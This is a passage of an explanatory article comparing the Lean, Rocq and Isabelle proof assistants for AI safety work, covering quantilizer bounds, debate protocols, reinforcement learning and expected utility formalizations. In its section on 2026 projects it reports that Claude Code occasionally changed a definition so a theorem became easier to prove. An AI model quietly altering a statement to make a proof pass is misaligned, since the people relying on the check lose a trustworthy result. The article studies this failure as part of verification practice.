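# Choosing between Lean, Rocq and Isabelle for AI safety formalization work

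## What are Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, and what could AI safety researchers formalize with them?

Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a proof. People, and increasingly AI systems, write the definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. Mathematicians use proof assistants to check proofs that are too long or intricate for a referee to verify with confidence. Engineers use them to prove that a compiler or an encryption routine meets its specification. AI safety researchers have reasons to do both. Their theorems about idealised agents rest on assumptions that are easy to get slightly wrong, and they depend on software, such as sandboxes and access controls, that a capable model might attack.

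Projects have tended to stay with the system they start in because they build on its library, hire from among its users, and produce developments that don't load in the other two. Lawrence Paulson argues in *Why not just use Lean?* that this is changing, because AI can now translate readable proofs between systems so easily that nobody will need to worry about which one they picked. He is Isabelle's original author and so has a stake, but his claim is serious and affects almost everything that follows.

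### From definition to checked proof

Work in a proof assistant begins with definitions. To prove something about reversing lists, a user first defines reversal. The empty list reverses to itself, and a list with first element x and remainder xs reverses to the reverse of xs followed by x. The user then writes the statement, which is the formal sentence to be proved. In this example, the statement is that appending ys to xs and reversing the combined list gives the reverse of ys followed by the reverse of xs.

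The user then proves the statement by giving commands, called tactics, and rarely writes the proof out in the primitive rules of logic. Each tactic carries out one or more steps, and the screen shows what remains to be proved. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, uses this same example. Induction splits the problem into two cases, the empty list and a list with one more element, and the tactic `simp`, which rewrites with known equations, proves both. If the user instead claims that the reverse of [1, 2, 3] is [1, 2, 3], `simp` reduces the claim to False and Lean reports an error.

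Users don't have to trust `simp`, because a small part of the proof assistant, the kernel, determines whether the proof is accepted. In Lean, each tactic produces a term, which is a complete proof in the core logic, and the kernel only checks these terms. According to the Lean reference manual, bugs in tactics therefore do not threaten soundness. Rocq works in much the same way. Isabelle gets the same protection from a method that goes back to LCF, an early proof assistant from Edinburgh. Paulson explains that Isabelle's kernel is a data type of theorems whose only constructors are the inference rules. A program can obtain a theorem only by applying those rules, and Isabelle doesn't need to keep the proof afterwards.

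According to the Lean manual, when the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. This is useful only if the statement expresses what its author meant, which the kernel cannot check.

An axiom is a statement that a file assumes without proof. Axioms are risky because anything can be proved from a false one, and according to the Lean manual, Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest. Lean and Isabelle also have `sorry`, a less risky placeholder for a missing proof; Rocq's counterpart is `Admitted`. Placeholders let a team outline a development first and fill in the proofs later, but a finished development should contain none. In Lean, the command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a proof depends on, including `sorry`. L4YAML, a Lean project at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, has a typical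 rule. Its *Zero-Axiom Policy* allows no `sorry` and no axioms beyond the three that come with Lean.

Such a rule is necessary and easy to enforce, but it doesn't catch false hypotheses. On the Lean community's chat, Pechersky and Rute (2022) discussed a theorem that assumes 1 = 2 and concludes that 3 = 4. The proof is correct and the axiom report lists nothing, so only a person who reads the hypotheses will catch the problem. When the same falsehood entered through a `sorry` instead, the report showed it.

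The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for a verified result to hold. For a theorem in pure mathematics, it includes only the kernel (or an independent checker) and the axioms, but it can be much larger for a program that people will run.

### Where the three systems come from

Formal proof on computers is older than Lean, Rocq and Isabelle. N. G. de Bruijn had AUTOMATH working in 1968. Paulson recalls that by 1977 Jutting had used it to formalise a whole textbook on the foundations of analysis, up to the construction of the complex numbers. AUTOMATH's notation was horrible and nothing was automatic. Much of what the present systems have added is automation and libraries.

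Isabelle is one of the two older systems here, and the organisers of the Isabelle Workshop celebrated its fortieth anniversary in 2026. Paulson designed it as a generic framework for setting up different logics, and Isabelle/HOL, which uses higher-order logic, soon became the version nearly everyone uses. According to the Isabelle website, it was originally developed at the University of Cambridge and the Technische Universität München, and people at many institutions now contribute. Makarius Wenzel added Isar, a language for human-readable proofs, in 1999, and he still manages the releases. *Release Candidates for Isabelle2026* (Makarius, 2026) gives 24 October 2026 as the date for the newest version, Isabelle2026, which is available from the Isabelle installation page. Isabelle's best-known use in software is the verification of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Its landmark proofs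 in mathematics include Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Users publish their developments in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a refereed collection that the maintainers keep compatible with each release.

Rocq was called Coq until version 9.0 completed the name change in March 2025 (Rocq, 2025). Wikipedia's *Rocq* dates the first release to 1 May 1989 and lists nine original authors, starting with Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet. The French research bodies Inria and CNRS support much of the work, but Gallego Arias, Sozeau and colleagues (2026) also list contributors to the current series from Microsoft, EPFL and the organisation that develops Lean. Version 9.2.0 came out on 27 March 2026 (Rocq, 2026). In July, gares (2026) announced a release candidate for 9.3 on the project's forum and expected the final version about a month later. OCaml's *package coq-core* (2026) lists typical applications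 of Rocq, including CompCert, a verified C compiler, and the Feit–Thompson theorem, a result in group theory known for its long proof.

Lean is the youngest of the three. The Lean manual says that de Moura launched it at Microsoft Research in 2013 and released version 0.1 in June 2014. A non-profit, the Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), has developed it since July 2023, with de Moura (now at Amazon Web Services) as chief architect. Paulson attributes Lean's popularity with mathematicians partly to chance. In his account, Tom Hales chose Lean for a library of the definitions that working mathematicians use, not necessarily their proofs, and Kevin Buzzard heard about the plan and tried Lean out for teaching. The community's library, Mathlib, dates from 2017. AI companies later took up Lean too. The timeline in Lean FRO's *About* includes AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that reached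 silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and Anthropic's announcement in September 2026 of a Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. Version 4.34.0 came out on 14 September 2026. Its release notes, in Lean (2026), open with fixes for three soundness bugs, which could have let a deliberately constructed input make Lean accept a proof of something false.

### What safety researchers might formalize

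Some safety research consists of theorems. A researcher might bound the damage that an agent of a certain design can do, show that a weak judge can supervise two stronger debaters under stated assumptions, or prove how much data a learner needs before its errors become rare. This work needs a library of probability, analysis and game theory, as well as definitions of concepts such as "agent" and "overseer" that no library is likely to contain in the right form. The main product is a proof, which nobody runs as a program. In such cases, Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* notes, it is enough to trust the checker, and several independent checkers can check the same proof. Anyone who relies on the theorem must still understand its statement.

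Researchers could also verify the software that AI systems run on, such as operating systems, compilers, cryptographic libraries and access-control services, because a flaw in any of these can undo a safeguard that was sound on paper. This requires a formal account of what a program in C or Rust does when it runs, and a lot of automation, since the proofs are mostly long and tedious rather than deep. Lean FRO's examples include Amazon's access-policy language Cedar, Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt, and SampCert, a set of differential-privacy routines that Amazon has deployed. Verifying software also enlarges the trusted computing base. SymCrypt's verification uses Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust programs into Lean, so any assumptions built into Aeneas about the original program must be trusted too. For a verified program written in Lean and compiled to native code, the trusted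 computing base also includes Lean's compiler, its runtime and, by default, the LLVM code generator.

Researchers can also prove theorems about machine-learning systems. For example, they can define a neural network as a function and prove that no small change to an image can alter its classification. This requires real analysis and heavy computation, because the theorem concerns particular weights and there may be very many of them. Researchers also have to choose between modeling the network with real numbers and with the rounded floating-point numbers that a chip uses. A property that holds for the real numbers may fail in floating point, so proving it for the real numbers doesn't prove it for the deployed network. TorchLean, released in May 2026, connects Lean to the machine-learning framework PyTorch. So far, dedicated verifiers have handled the larger networks. Citing such work, Dalrymple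 (2023) noted in *Mathematics for Safe AI* that formal methods already applied to some systems with more than a hundred million parameters.

Much of the demand for this work comes from guaranteed safe AI, which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) as an alternative to relying on tests. Testers can miss faults; OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, they observe, and users got round its precautions within a day of release. The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including any uncertainty about those effects. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, which may be a formal proof or a bound on the probability of a violation. A proof assistant is very well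 suited to the verifier's job. The other two components go into the statement to be proved, and the proof assistant's kernel cannot check that they are right. They are also the hard ones, because requiring that a system never harm a human takes formal definitions of harm and causation, and the world model has to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. In an earlier paper, which set out the case for what became the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Dalrymple conceded that formally verifying fully general AI may be impossible and hoped instead for certified solutions to particular tasks. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for agents that learn formally analysable world models themselves and correct them as they go, which would mean that the statement to be proved kept changing.

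### A worked example: the cost bound for quantilizers

A quantilizer is an agent that optimises only moderately. It samples from the best-scoring fraction q of a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a human might take in its place. An ordinary optimiser instead picks the highest-scoring action, which may be a strange and harmful one that exploits a mistake in the scoring. A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The bound below depends only on this property.

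Suppose there are finitely many actions. Let g(a) be the base probability of action a, and let c(a) ≥ 0 be its cost. The expected cost under the base distribution is C = Σ g(a)c(a). Suppose the agent picks each action a with probability p(a) ≤ g(a)/q. The claim is that the agent's expected cost is at most C/q.

For the proof, take any action a. Since c(a) is not negative, multiplying both sides of p(a) ≤ g(a)/q by it preserves the inequality, so p(a)c(a) ≤ g(a)c(a)/q. Summing over all actions gives

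$$\sum_a p(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a g(a)\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{C}{q}.$$

With q = 0.1 and C = 0.02, the bound is 0.2. No smaller bound holds in general. If one action has base probability 0.02 and cost 1, and all the others have cost 0, then C = 0.02. The agent may pick the costly action with probability up to 0.2, so its expected cost can reach 0.2.

Here is how the statement might look in each system. These are uncompiled sketches, with a placeholder where the proof would go. In Lean, with Mathlib:

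```lean
-- uncompiled sketch
theorem quantilizer_cost {A : Type*} [Fintype A]
    (g p c : A → ℝ) (q C : ℝ)
    (hq : 0 < q) (hq1 : q ≤ 1)
    (hg : ∀ a, 0 ≤ g a) (hg1 : ∑ a, g a = 1)
    (hp : ∀ a, 0 ≤ p a) (hp1 : ∑ a, p a = 1)
    (hc : ∀ a, 0 ≤ c a)
    (hC : ∑ a, g a * c a = C)
    (hcap : ∀ a, p a ≤ g a / q) :
    ∑ a, p a * c a ≤ C / q := by
  sorry
```

In Rocq, with the Mathematical Components library, where R may be any ordered field and the real numbers are one case:

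```coq
(* uncompiled sketch *)
Theorem quantilizer_cost (R : realFieldType) (A : finType)
    (g p c : A -> R) (q C : R) :
  0 < q -> q <= 1 ->
  (forall a, 0 <= g a) -> \sum_a g a = 1 ->
  (forall a, 0 <= p a) -> \sum_a p a = 1 ->
  (forall a, 0 <= c a) ->
  \sum_a g a * c a = C ->
  (forall a, p a <= g a / q) ->
  \sum_a p a * c a <= C / q.
Proof. Admitted.
```

In Isabelle/HOL:

```isabelle
(* uncompiled sketch *)
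theorem quantilizer_cost:
  fixes g p c :: "'a::finite ⇒ real" and q C :: real
  assumes "0 < q" and "q ≤ 1"
    and "⋀a. 0 ≤ g a" and "(∑a∈UNIV. g a) = 1"
    and "⋀a. 0 ≤ p a" and "(∑a∈UNIV. p a) = 1"
    and "⋀a. 0 ≤ c a"
    and "(∑a∈UNIV. g a * c a) = C"
    and "⋀a. p a ≤ g a / q"
  shows "(∑a∈UNIV. p a * c a) ≤ C / q"
  sorry
```

For a theorem this small, the choice of system hardly matters because the differences are mostly in syntax. Once a real proof has replaced the placeholder and the kernel has accepted it, a human still has to read everything above the proof, but not the proof itself, whoever or whatever wrote it.

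Take the cap on the agent's probabilities, p(a) ≤ g(a)/q. Suppose that the author, or an AI system drafting the file, writes `g a * q` there by mistake. For any q below 1 the agent's probabilities then add up to at most q, yet another hypothesis requires them to add up to 1. No agent satisfies both. The theorem is still provable, the axiom report is still clean, and for every q below 1 the result is about nothing at all. A good defence is to prove a companion theorem that some agent does meet the hypotheses. (For the correct version, p = g will do.)

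The theorem assumes that costs are nonnegative, which may be false in the application. If two actions each have base probability one half and their costs are 1 and −1, then C = 0. With q = 0.5, the agent may choose the costly action every time. Its expected cost is then 1, but the formula would give a bound of 0. A project that counts benefits as negative costs therefore can't use this theorem.

Division also needs care, because proof assistants commonly define x/0 as 0. This convention is justified in Lean as the most convenient, and a proof of the bound would go through without the hypothesis 0 < q. The proof would also go through without the hypotheses that g and p are probabilities, since the argument above never used them. They are included so that the statement describes what its author has in mind. In a longer development, the same care has to extend to every definition the statement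 mentions, and to notation, because a Lean file can change what a symbol stands for. Even the stronger checks in the Lean manual rely on imported libraries not having used this to change the meaning of a theorem.

The statement covers only a single choice. An agent that chooses a thousand times, under the same cap and with the same costs, could have a total expected cost of 200. None of the three files supports the figure of 0.02 either, so somebody has to estimate it from how often the base distribution leads to harm and how bad the harm is.

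## Which AI safety results have been formalized, and in which system?

Few theorems from AI safety research have machine-checked proofs, and most of those proofs are in Lean. Neighbouring subjects have been formalized for longer and in a wider range of systems. Reinforcement learning results have been formalized in all three systems, the expected utility theorem has been formalized in Isabelle and Lean, and the best-known framework for machine ethics runs in Isabelle.

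### Debate, in Lean

Geoffrey Irving has formalized in Lean the main debate protocol for uncertain judgements from a 2023 paper he co-authored. Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems more capable than their judges. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human decides who won, in the hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth. In the original 2018 analysis, the honest side might need exponentially many steps to make its case. The 2023 paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras), gives protocols in which a polynomial number is enough.

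Human judgement enters the protocol as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no. Its answers may be random, so the same question might get a yes three times in four. A long computation consults the oracle many times. One debater, A, claims that the computation returns 1 with probability at least 2/3, and the other, B, disputes this. For each bit of the computation in turn, A states the probability that it is 1, and the bit is then drawn at random with that probability. If B thinks the stated probability is wrong, B can stop the debate. The verifier then asks the oracle about that step repeatedly and compares the frequency of yes answers with A's figure. If B never objects, the verifier accepts the final bit as the answer.

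Suppose A is reviewing studies on caffeine and learning and leaves one out because of a serious flaw. A must state the probability that a human rater would agree about the flaw, such as 3/4. If B then objects, A wins if about three quarters of the raters agree.

Small errors are a danger here, because a shift of 1/T in each of T steps can add up to something large. The theorem therefore assumes that the computation is K-Lipschitz: if the oracle's probabilities change by at most δ, the probability that the computation returns 1 changes by at most Kδ. Theorem 6.2 of the paper is then as follows. Let a K-Lipschitz machine decide a question in time T, with oracle queries of length l. There is a debate protocol in which

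- the debaters run in time O(K²T log T);
- the verifier runs in time O(K² + l log T) and makes O(K²) oracle queries;
- the verifier accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5, and a false one with probability at most 2/5.

The protocol uses cross-examination, meaning that the players can question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate.

The result is attractive for human oversight because, for a fixed K, the number of oracle queries, and so the amount of human judgement needed, does not grow with the computation's length T. But K can grow as fast as T, and the advantage disappears once K reaches √T. The number of queries can also be large. In the paper's protocol the verifier draws 192d² log 100 samples, with d = 150K, which is about 20 million when K = 1. The theorem describes how the number of queries grows and is not a practical estimate of the work human raters would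 have to do.

The Lean version of the paper's theorem leaves out space complexity and counts only oracle queries toward running time, according to the project's README (Reservoir, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*). So Lean has checked that the protocol gives the right answer and how many queries each player makes, but not the running times above. The README also gives a different definition of a Lipschitz machine, which makes the Lean theorem slightly stronger than the paper's. The constants differ too, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues tell readers who are unsure to trust the formal ones.

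Irving used Lean mostly because he wanted to learn Lean 4. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, his announcement on the Lean community's chat, Irving (2023) called it "a fairly simple theorem". The project has seven files. It takes its general mathematics from Mathlib but not its probability distributions, because Mathlib's type repeatedly required proofs that sums converge. Irving wrote a type for distributions with finitely many possible outcomes, which doesn't need these proofs, but said he wasn't perfectly confident that this was the right decision. Eric Wieser reviewed the code. The proof was fine, but Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who knows Lean well, couldn't tell from the theorem statement what it proved. In a parallel thread, he asked what "completeness 3/5 and soundness 3/5" meant. Irving explained that both were probabilities of success and conceded that his statement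 was "pretty lazy".

Irving hoped to formalize follow-up results on the same foundation, but the files listed in the README cover only the 2023 protocol. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) introduces a new protocol to deal with dishonest debaters who build arguments whose flaws are very hard to find. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two debaters with a single prover.

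### Reinforcement learning, in all three

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of an agent that acts under uncertainty. In each state the agent picks an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. A policy is a rule for picking actions. If the probabilities T(s, a, s′) and rewards R(s, a, s′) are known, value iteration finds a policy that is as good as possible, or nearly so. It starts with a guess V₀ at how much each state is worth and improves it repeatedly:

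$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\bigl(R(s,a,s') + \gamma V_n(s')\bigr).$$

The number γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Each round multiplies the greatest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.95, less than 1% of the original error remains after a hundred rounds. Convergence then follows from Banach's fixed-point theorem.

In *CertRL* (2020), Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues, mostly at IBM Research, formalized this argument in Rocq. Earlier work on safe reinforcement learning had proved that an agent respects some constraint but had trusted the learning algorithm without proof, and they wanted to start closing that gap. They took Banach's theorem from an existing Rocq development and their real analysis from the Coquelicot library. They wrote their own basic probability theory, although several Rocq libraries already had it, and suggested that a later version might build on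 one of those. They avoided probability over infinite histories by extending a distribution over finitely many states one step at a time, which kept their proofs short. The proof that the greedy policy is optimal takes about as many lines as its English counterpart. They didn't verify an efficient program, so part of the gap remained.

In Isabelle, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, of the Technische Universität München, went further towards usable software. *Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (2021), an entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs, adds rewards to Johannes Hölzl's existing Isabelle theory of MDPs and proves when an optimal policy exists. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes* (2022) verifies value iteration and three related algorithms. The whole development has about 13,000 lines. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz defined a policy's value as textbooks do, by averaging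 over infinite histories, and proved that the step-by-step formula in CertRL gives the same value. CertRL considers only deterministic policies, and they proved that these do as well as any that randomise or remember the past. They call Isabelle's library of formalized mathematics crucial to the project's viability.

The Isabelle work also corrected the standard textbook, by Martin Puterman. At one point he assumes without argument that some decision rule attains a maximum, so the formalization had to add a proof. He also gives no proof that Gauss-Seidel value iteration returns a nearly optimal policy. The formalization could prove this only after changing the algorithm's last step, and the changed version is the one people should run.

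Isabelle's code generator turned the verified definitions into Standard ML, so people can run them. The verified code computes with exact fractions, which slow it down because they get longer with every round. On 47 planning problems, with a limit of four hours and 4 GB each, exact value iteration solved 24. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz then used a fast, unverified Rust program for most of the rounds and gave its result to the verified code for one final exact round. This combination solved 40. The guarantee still holds because the final round doesn't depend on where its starting values came from. However, the program that reads the problem files is unverified, so it is part of the trusted computing base.

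Value iteration needs the transition probabilities, and a learning agent usually doesn't have them. Q-learning works from experience instead. It keeps an estimate q(s, a) of the value of each action in each state. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward R and arriving in s′, it moves the estimate a little way, set by a step size α, towards what it has just seen:

$$q(s,a) \leftarrow q(s,a) + \alpha\bigl(R + \gamma \max_b q(s',b) - q(s,a)\bigr).$$

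*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) proves in Lean that Q-learning's estimates converge to the optimal values with probability 1. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and a fixed policy for gathering experience. Under that policy, the agent must be able to get from any state-action pair to any other without being locked into a cycle. The step size at time t must be 1/(t+2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1. The paper also proves convergence for linear temporal difference learning, which estimates the value of a fixed policy as a weighted sum of features.

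Zhang wanted machine-checked proofs because published proofs in this area have a poor record. He cites a peer-reviewed paper from 2012 whose erratum retracts a major result, and a textbook whose second edition repairs a major gap in the first. Rocq and Isabelle already had Dvoretzky's theorem, a general result about noisy iterations, and Mark Chevallier, who formalized it in Isabelle, thought a proof for Q-learning was then very close. Zhang disagrees because, for Q-learning in the form above, one must also prove that the step sizes at every state-action pair add up to infinity with probability 1, which is true under moderate assumptions but hard to formalize.

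| | Rocq: Vajjha and colleagues | Isabelle: Schäffeler and Abdulaziz | Lean: Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition probabilities | Known | Known | Unknown to the learner |
| Main result | Value and policy iteration converge | Four algorithms return optimal or nearly optimal policies | Q-learning and linear temporal difference learning converge |
| Infinite histories | Avoided | Used | Used |
| Verified program | No | Yes | No |

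None of these theorems is about alignment. The Q-learning theorem proves convergence to the best policy for the reward received, whether or not that reward expresses what anyone wanted, and it does not cover large neural networks. The Isabelle work has the most direct safety use, because guaranteed safe AI requires bounding the probability of reaching a bad state, and Isabelle already has verified tools for this when the world model is an MDP of manageable size. Schäffeler's dissertation, *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes* (2025), includes a verified checker for such results from Storm, a widely used unverified tool. In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) addressed speed with a program that uses ordinary floating-point numbers but always rounds in the safe direction,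 so that its bounds still hold. For larger models with a compact description, *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024) uses an unverified solver for the linear programming and a verified program to check the solution.

### Expected utility, in Isabelle and Lean

Julian Parsert and Cezary Kaliszyk published an Isabelle proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem in the Archive of Formal Proofs in 2018. Much of the theory of idealised agents assumes that they maximise expected utility, and this theorem is the usual justification. It concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. If those preferences satisfy a few axioms, there is a utility function on outcomes such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. Parsert and Kaliszyk proved that the axioms are necessary as well as sufficient.

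*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalizes the theorem in Lean with Mathlib, but one of the axioms is wrong. Li presents the work as a foundation for applications that include AI alignment, and expects it to enable systems that "provably adhere to principles of rational choice". Because of the error, the work does not support these claims.

The faulty axiom is continuity. In its usual form, if lottery p is strictly better than q, and q is strictly better than r, then some mixture of p and r is strictly better than q, and another is strictly worse. Li's version allows ties: p need only be at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, as long as p is strictly better than r. Suppose p and q are the same certain prize and r is nothing. These lotteries meet Li's conditions, so the axiom implies that the agent strictly prefers some gamble between the prize and nothing, with a nonzero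 chance of nothing, to having the prize for certain.

No expected utility maximiser who wants the prize has such a preference, and Li's independence axiom rules it out. Under that axiom, if p is strictly better than r, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion preserves the preference. If the third lottery is p itself, the first mixture is the certain prize and the second is the gamble, so the certain prize is strictly better. The two axioms therefore contradict each other whenever the agent strictly prefers one lottery to another. The theorem remains true, but it applies only to agents that are indifferent between all lotteries, whose preferences are represented by a constant utility function.

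The same condition appears in Li's English and in the Lean code printed beside it, so the mistake is not a transcription error. Lean's axiom report would not reveal it, because Li's axioms enter as hypotheses about the preference relation. A companion theorem like the one suggested for the quantilizer bound would miss it if the example were the indifferent agent, so the example has to be an agent that strictly prefers some outcomes to others. Trying to prove the converse would also have exposed the mistake, because the converse is false under Li's axiom. Parsert and Kaliszyk's theorem has this protection because it proves both directions.

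Requiring strict preferences would easily fix the theorem, but the corrected version would still establish little about alignment. An agent that always prefers the lottery more likely to cause a disaster satisfies every axiom in its usual form. Li's claim about executable code also needs qualification. The Lean file marks its equality test for lotteries as noncomputable, so at least that part cannot run.

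### Neural networks and machine ethics

All three systems have work on neural networks, but the projects prove such different things that they hardly compete. The oldest is CertiGrad, which Daniel Selsam and colleagues wrote in an early version of Lean in 2017. According to Vajjha and colleagues, its main theorem is that, for a certain kind of program, the gradients sampled during training are correct on average. In 2019, Alexander Bagnall and Gordon Stewart used Rocq to prove bounds on how much worse a learned model can do on new data than on its training data. Zhang mentions a more recent Lean project, FoML, with similar bounds. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz point out that the automatic solvers used to check individual networks cannot prove theorems like these about learning algorithms.

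Other projects concern particular networks. In 2023, Achim Brucker and Amy Stell defined feedforward networks in Isabelle and built a prototype that imports them from TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework. They demonstrated it on a network that reads digits on a dot-matrix display. The same year, Andrei Aleksandrov and Kim Völlinger used Rocq to study networks built from piecewise affine functions, which are made of flat or sloping pieces joined together. They proved that a procedure for turning a whole network into one such function is correct, which lets users prove properties of the network with Rocq's tactic for linear arithmetic. Both cases are small by the standards of current AI. TorchLean is the most recent attempt to bring a proof assistant closer to the tools that machine-learning engineers use.

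In machine ethics, Christoph Benzmüller, Xavier Parent and Leendert van der Torre used Isabelle for LogiKEy, a framework for testing formal theories of obligation that they published in 2020. A simple theory might tell an agent not to cause harm, and to help the victim if it does. In the simplest logics of obligation, rules about what to do after breaking another rule are known to produce contradictions or absurd conclusions. Researchers disagree about which logic is best, so LogiKEy's users define a candidate logic inside higher-order logic and write an ethical theory of their choice in it. They can then use Isabelle's automatic provers to look for unwanted consequences and its model finders to look for an example in which all the rules hold together. If they dislike the result, they can change the logic and try again. This process depends much more on quick automation than on a large mathematics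 library.

### Alignment results in 2026

The alignment formalizations of 2026 described here are all in Lean, but they differ in how much of the real problem their proofs cover. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) is about rules for AI agents that do security work. Lean checks the paper's formal core but not claims about a deployment, such as whether the hooks in an operating system's kernel are complete. Anyone applying the theorems to a running system has to accept these claims as explicit assumptions, which remain to be tested.

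*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), on recursive self-improvement in coding agents, reports that Lean has checked every result in its main list, with no axioms and no `sorry`. One of these theorems bounds a training error. Its proof replaces each mistake with an exponential that is at least as large, then writes the total as a product with one factor per round. Lean can check this algebra completely. Where a result has statistical content, the paper assumes that content as a hypothesis rather than deriving it. It marks these places in its index and gives examples showing that hypotheses can be met. The Lean files cannot settle whether real coding agents satisfy the statistical hypotheses, which is an empirical question.

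A mathematician with some Lean experience is raising money on Manifund, a site where donors fund small projects, to formalize existing alignment theory more systematically. The project would cover work by John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy, as well as older results on quantilizers and logical induction. The minimum budget is $7,000 for two months and the maximum is $30,000 for six. For each result, the mathematician would write a short article containing only definitions and claims, then a Lean file that states them with `sorry` in place of the proofs. AI systems would fill in most of the proofs, and a tool called Comparator would check that the finished file still proves the original statements.

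The proposer has seen Claude Code occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove, and so doesn't trust AI systems with the statements. *Lean Atlas* (2026) reports a related failure, "semantic hallucination", in which Lean accepts an AI-written statement that means something other than the original. People can also get statements wrong, as with the continuity axiom, where the mistake is in the English as well. The planned files would also contain sanity-check lemmas, which may matter more than who writes the definitions. A lemma stating that an agent can prefer a prize to nothing would have caught Li's error.

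The proposal also concedes that theoretical AI safety is held up more by a shortage of good definitions and conjectures than by a shortage of proofs, and that nobody has a good mathematical definition of a "safe" AI system. If so, making proofs easier to produce will speed up only part of the field. The debate theorem was ready for Lean because the paper behind it had already turned human judgement into an oracle and honesty into a winning strategy. Most of the safety thinking went into that step. The plan is worth the modest resources it needs mainly for results at the same stage, such as those on quantilizers.

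The division of labour it proposes may also be more cautious than researchers now find necessary. In November 2025 Zhang judged that language models could not reliably turn informal theorems into formal ones, although they had helped him finish his project in three months of part-time work with no previous knowledge of Lean. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) used AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to find the constructions, write the proofs and produce the Lean code, while its author chose the questions and checked the main formal definitions and statements. Lean has checked every numbered statement except some comparisons that rest on other people's results. The paper's mathematics is some distance from alignment, though it includes a formalization of a theorem of Kosoy's. So agents can now write the formal statements too,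 at least when a specialist checks the important ones. It is much less clear whether they would do as well on a concept like "overseer", which has no settled definition to compare with.

### How much did the choice of system matter?

The system affected how people proved results more than whether they could. Textbook proofs in reinforcement learning usually rely on differential equations. Zhang found very little in Mathlib about these or about control theory, so switched to a method based on a theorem of Robbins and Siegmund about random sequences that tend to decrease. The restriction to step sizes with ν above 2/3 comes from this method, not from Q-learning itself.

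In every system, some steps that mathematicians take without comment on paper required extra proof. To rearrange an infinite sum or take an average in a proof assistant, the user must first prove that the sum converges or that the average exists. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz found that Isabelle's otherwise strong automation failed at these points. In Lean, Zhang needed about 1,000 lines, a tenth of the project, to prove a single equation about conditional expectation that a human reader would accept at once. Irving and the CertRL team avoided the problem by allowing only finitely many outcomes. A safety project can often do the same, and this would probably save more work than changing systems.

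Isabelle has the clearest advantage of the three systems, in producing executable code. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz proved their algorithms correct in Isabelle and benchmarked the resulting code, and the later MDP tools build on that experience. Schäffeler says Isabelle suits the work partly because of the Archive of Formal Proofs and Sledgehammer, Isabelle's link to automatic provers. Lean can compile programs too, but Zhang's definitions are noncomputable because he was proving a theorem about Q-learning rather than implementing it.

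These projects are too few to support many more conclusions. The Rocq work dates from 2020, before language models could help, and Zhang had their help throughout, so his three months reflect the tools available in 2025 as much as they reflect Lean. People also chose systems for personal reasons, as Irving did. Their choices still affect later researchers, because someone who wants to formalize another debate protocol will find oracles and query counts ready-made in Lean, and someone who wants to bound the risk in an MDP will find the tools in Isabelle. The existing code may need work. The debate package depends on Mathlib 4.8.0, according to Reservoir's *debate* page, while Lean itself has reached 4.34. The Isabelle theory of MDPs with rewards is older than the debate proof, but its current document, *Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2026), is dated 6 February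 2026.

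## How do their logics and proof languages differ, and when does it matter?

Isabelle/HOL uses higher-order logic, while Lean and Rocq use versions of dependent type theory. In both logics, every expression has a type, such as "natural number" or "function from states to actions", and an expression is invalid if the types of its parts don't fit together. In higher-order logic, a type can depend on other types but not on values, so there is a type of lists of numbers but no type of lists of length n. Dependent type theory has both, because its types can also depend on values. *in praise of dependent types* (2010) gives the example of the days of a month, which form a type that depends on the month and, because of leap years, on the year.

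Zhang explains that in Lean, a theorem is a type and a proof is a term of that type. A function can therefore require a proof as an argument, and a record can store a proof next to ordinary data.

### One decision process, two encodings

Suppose an agent can read files, delete files and send email, but may send email only in states where a person has approved it. This is a Markov decision process whose available actions depend on the state. In CertRL, Vajjha and colleagues gave each state its own type of actions. In simplified form, their Rocq encoding is:

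```coq
(* simplified sketch *)
Record MDP := {
  state  : Type;
  act    : state -> Type;
  trans  : forall s, act s -> Pmf state;
  reward : forall s, act s -> state -> R
}.
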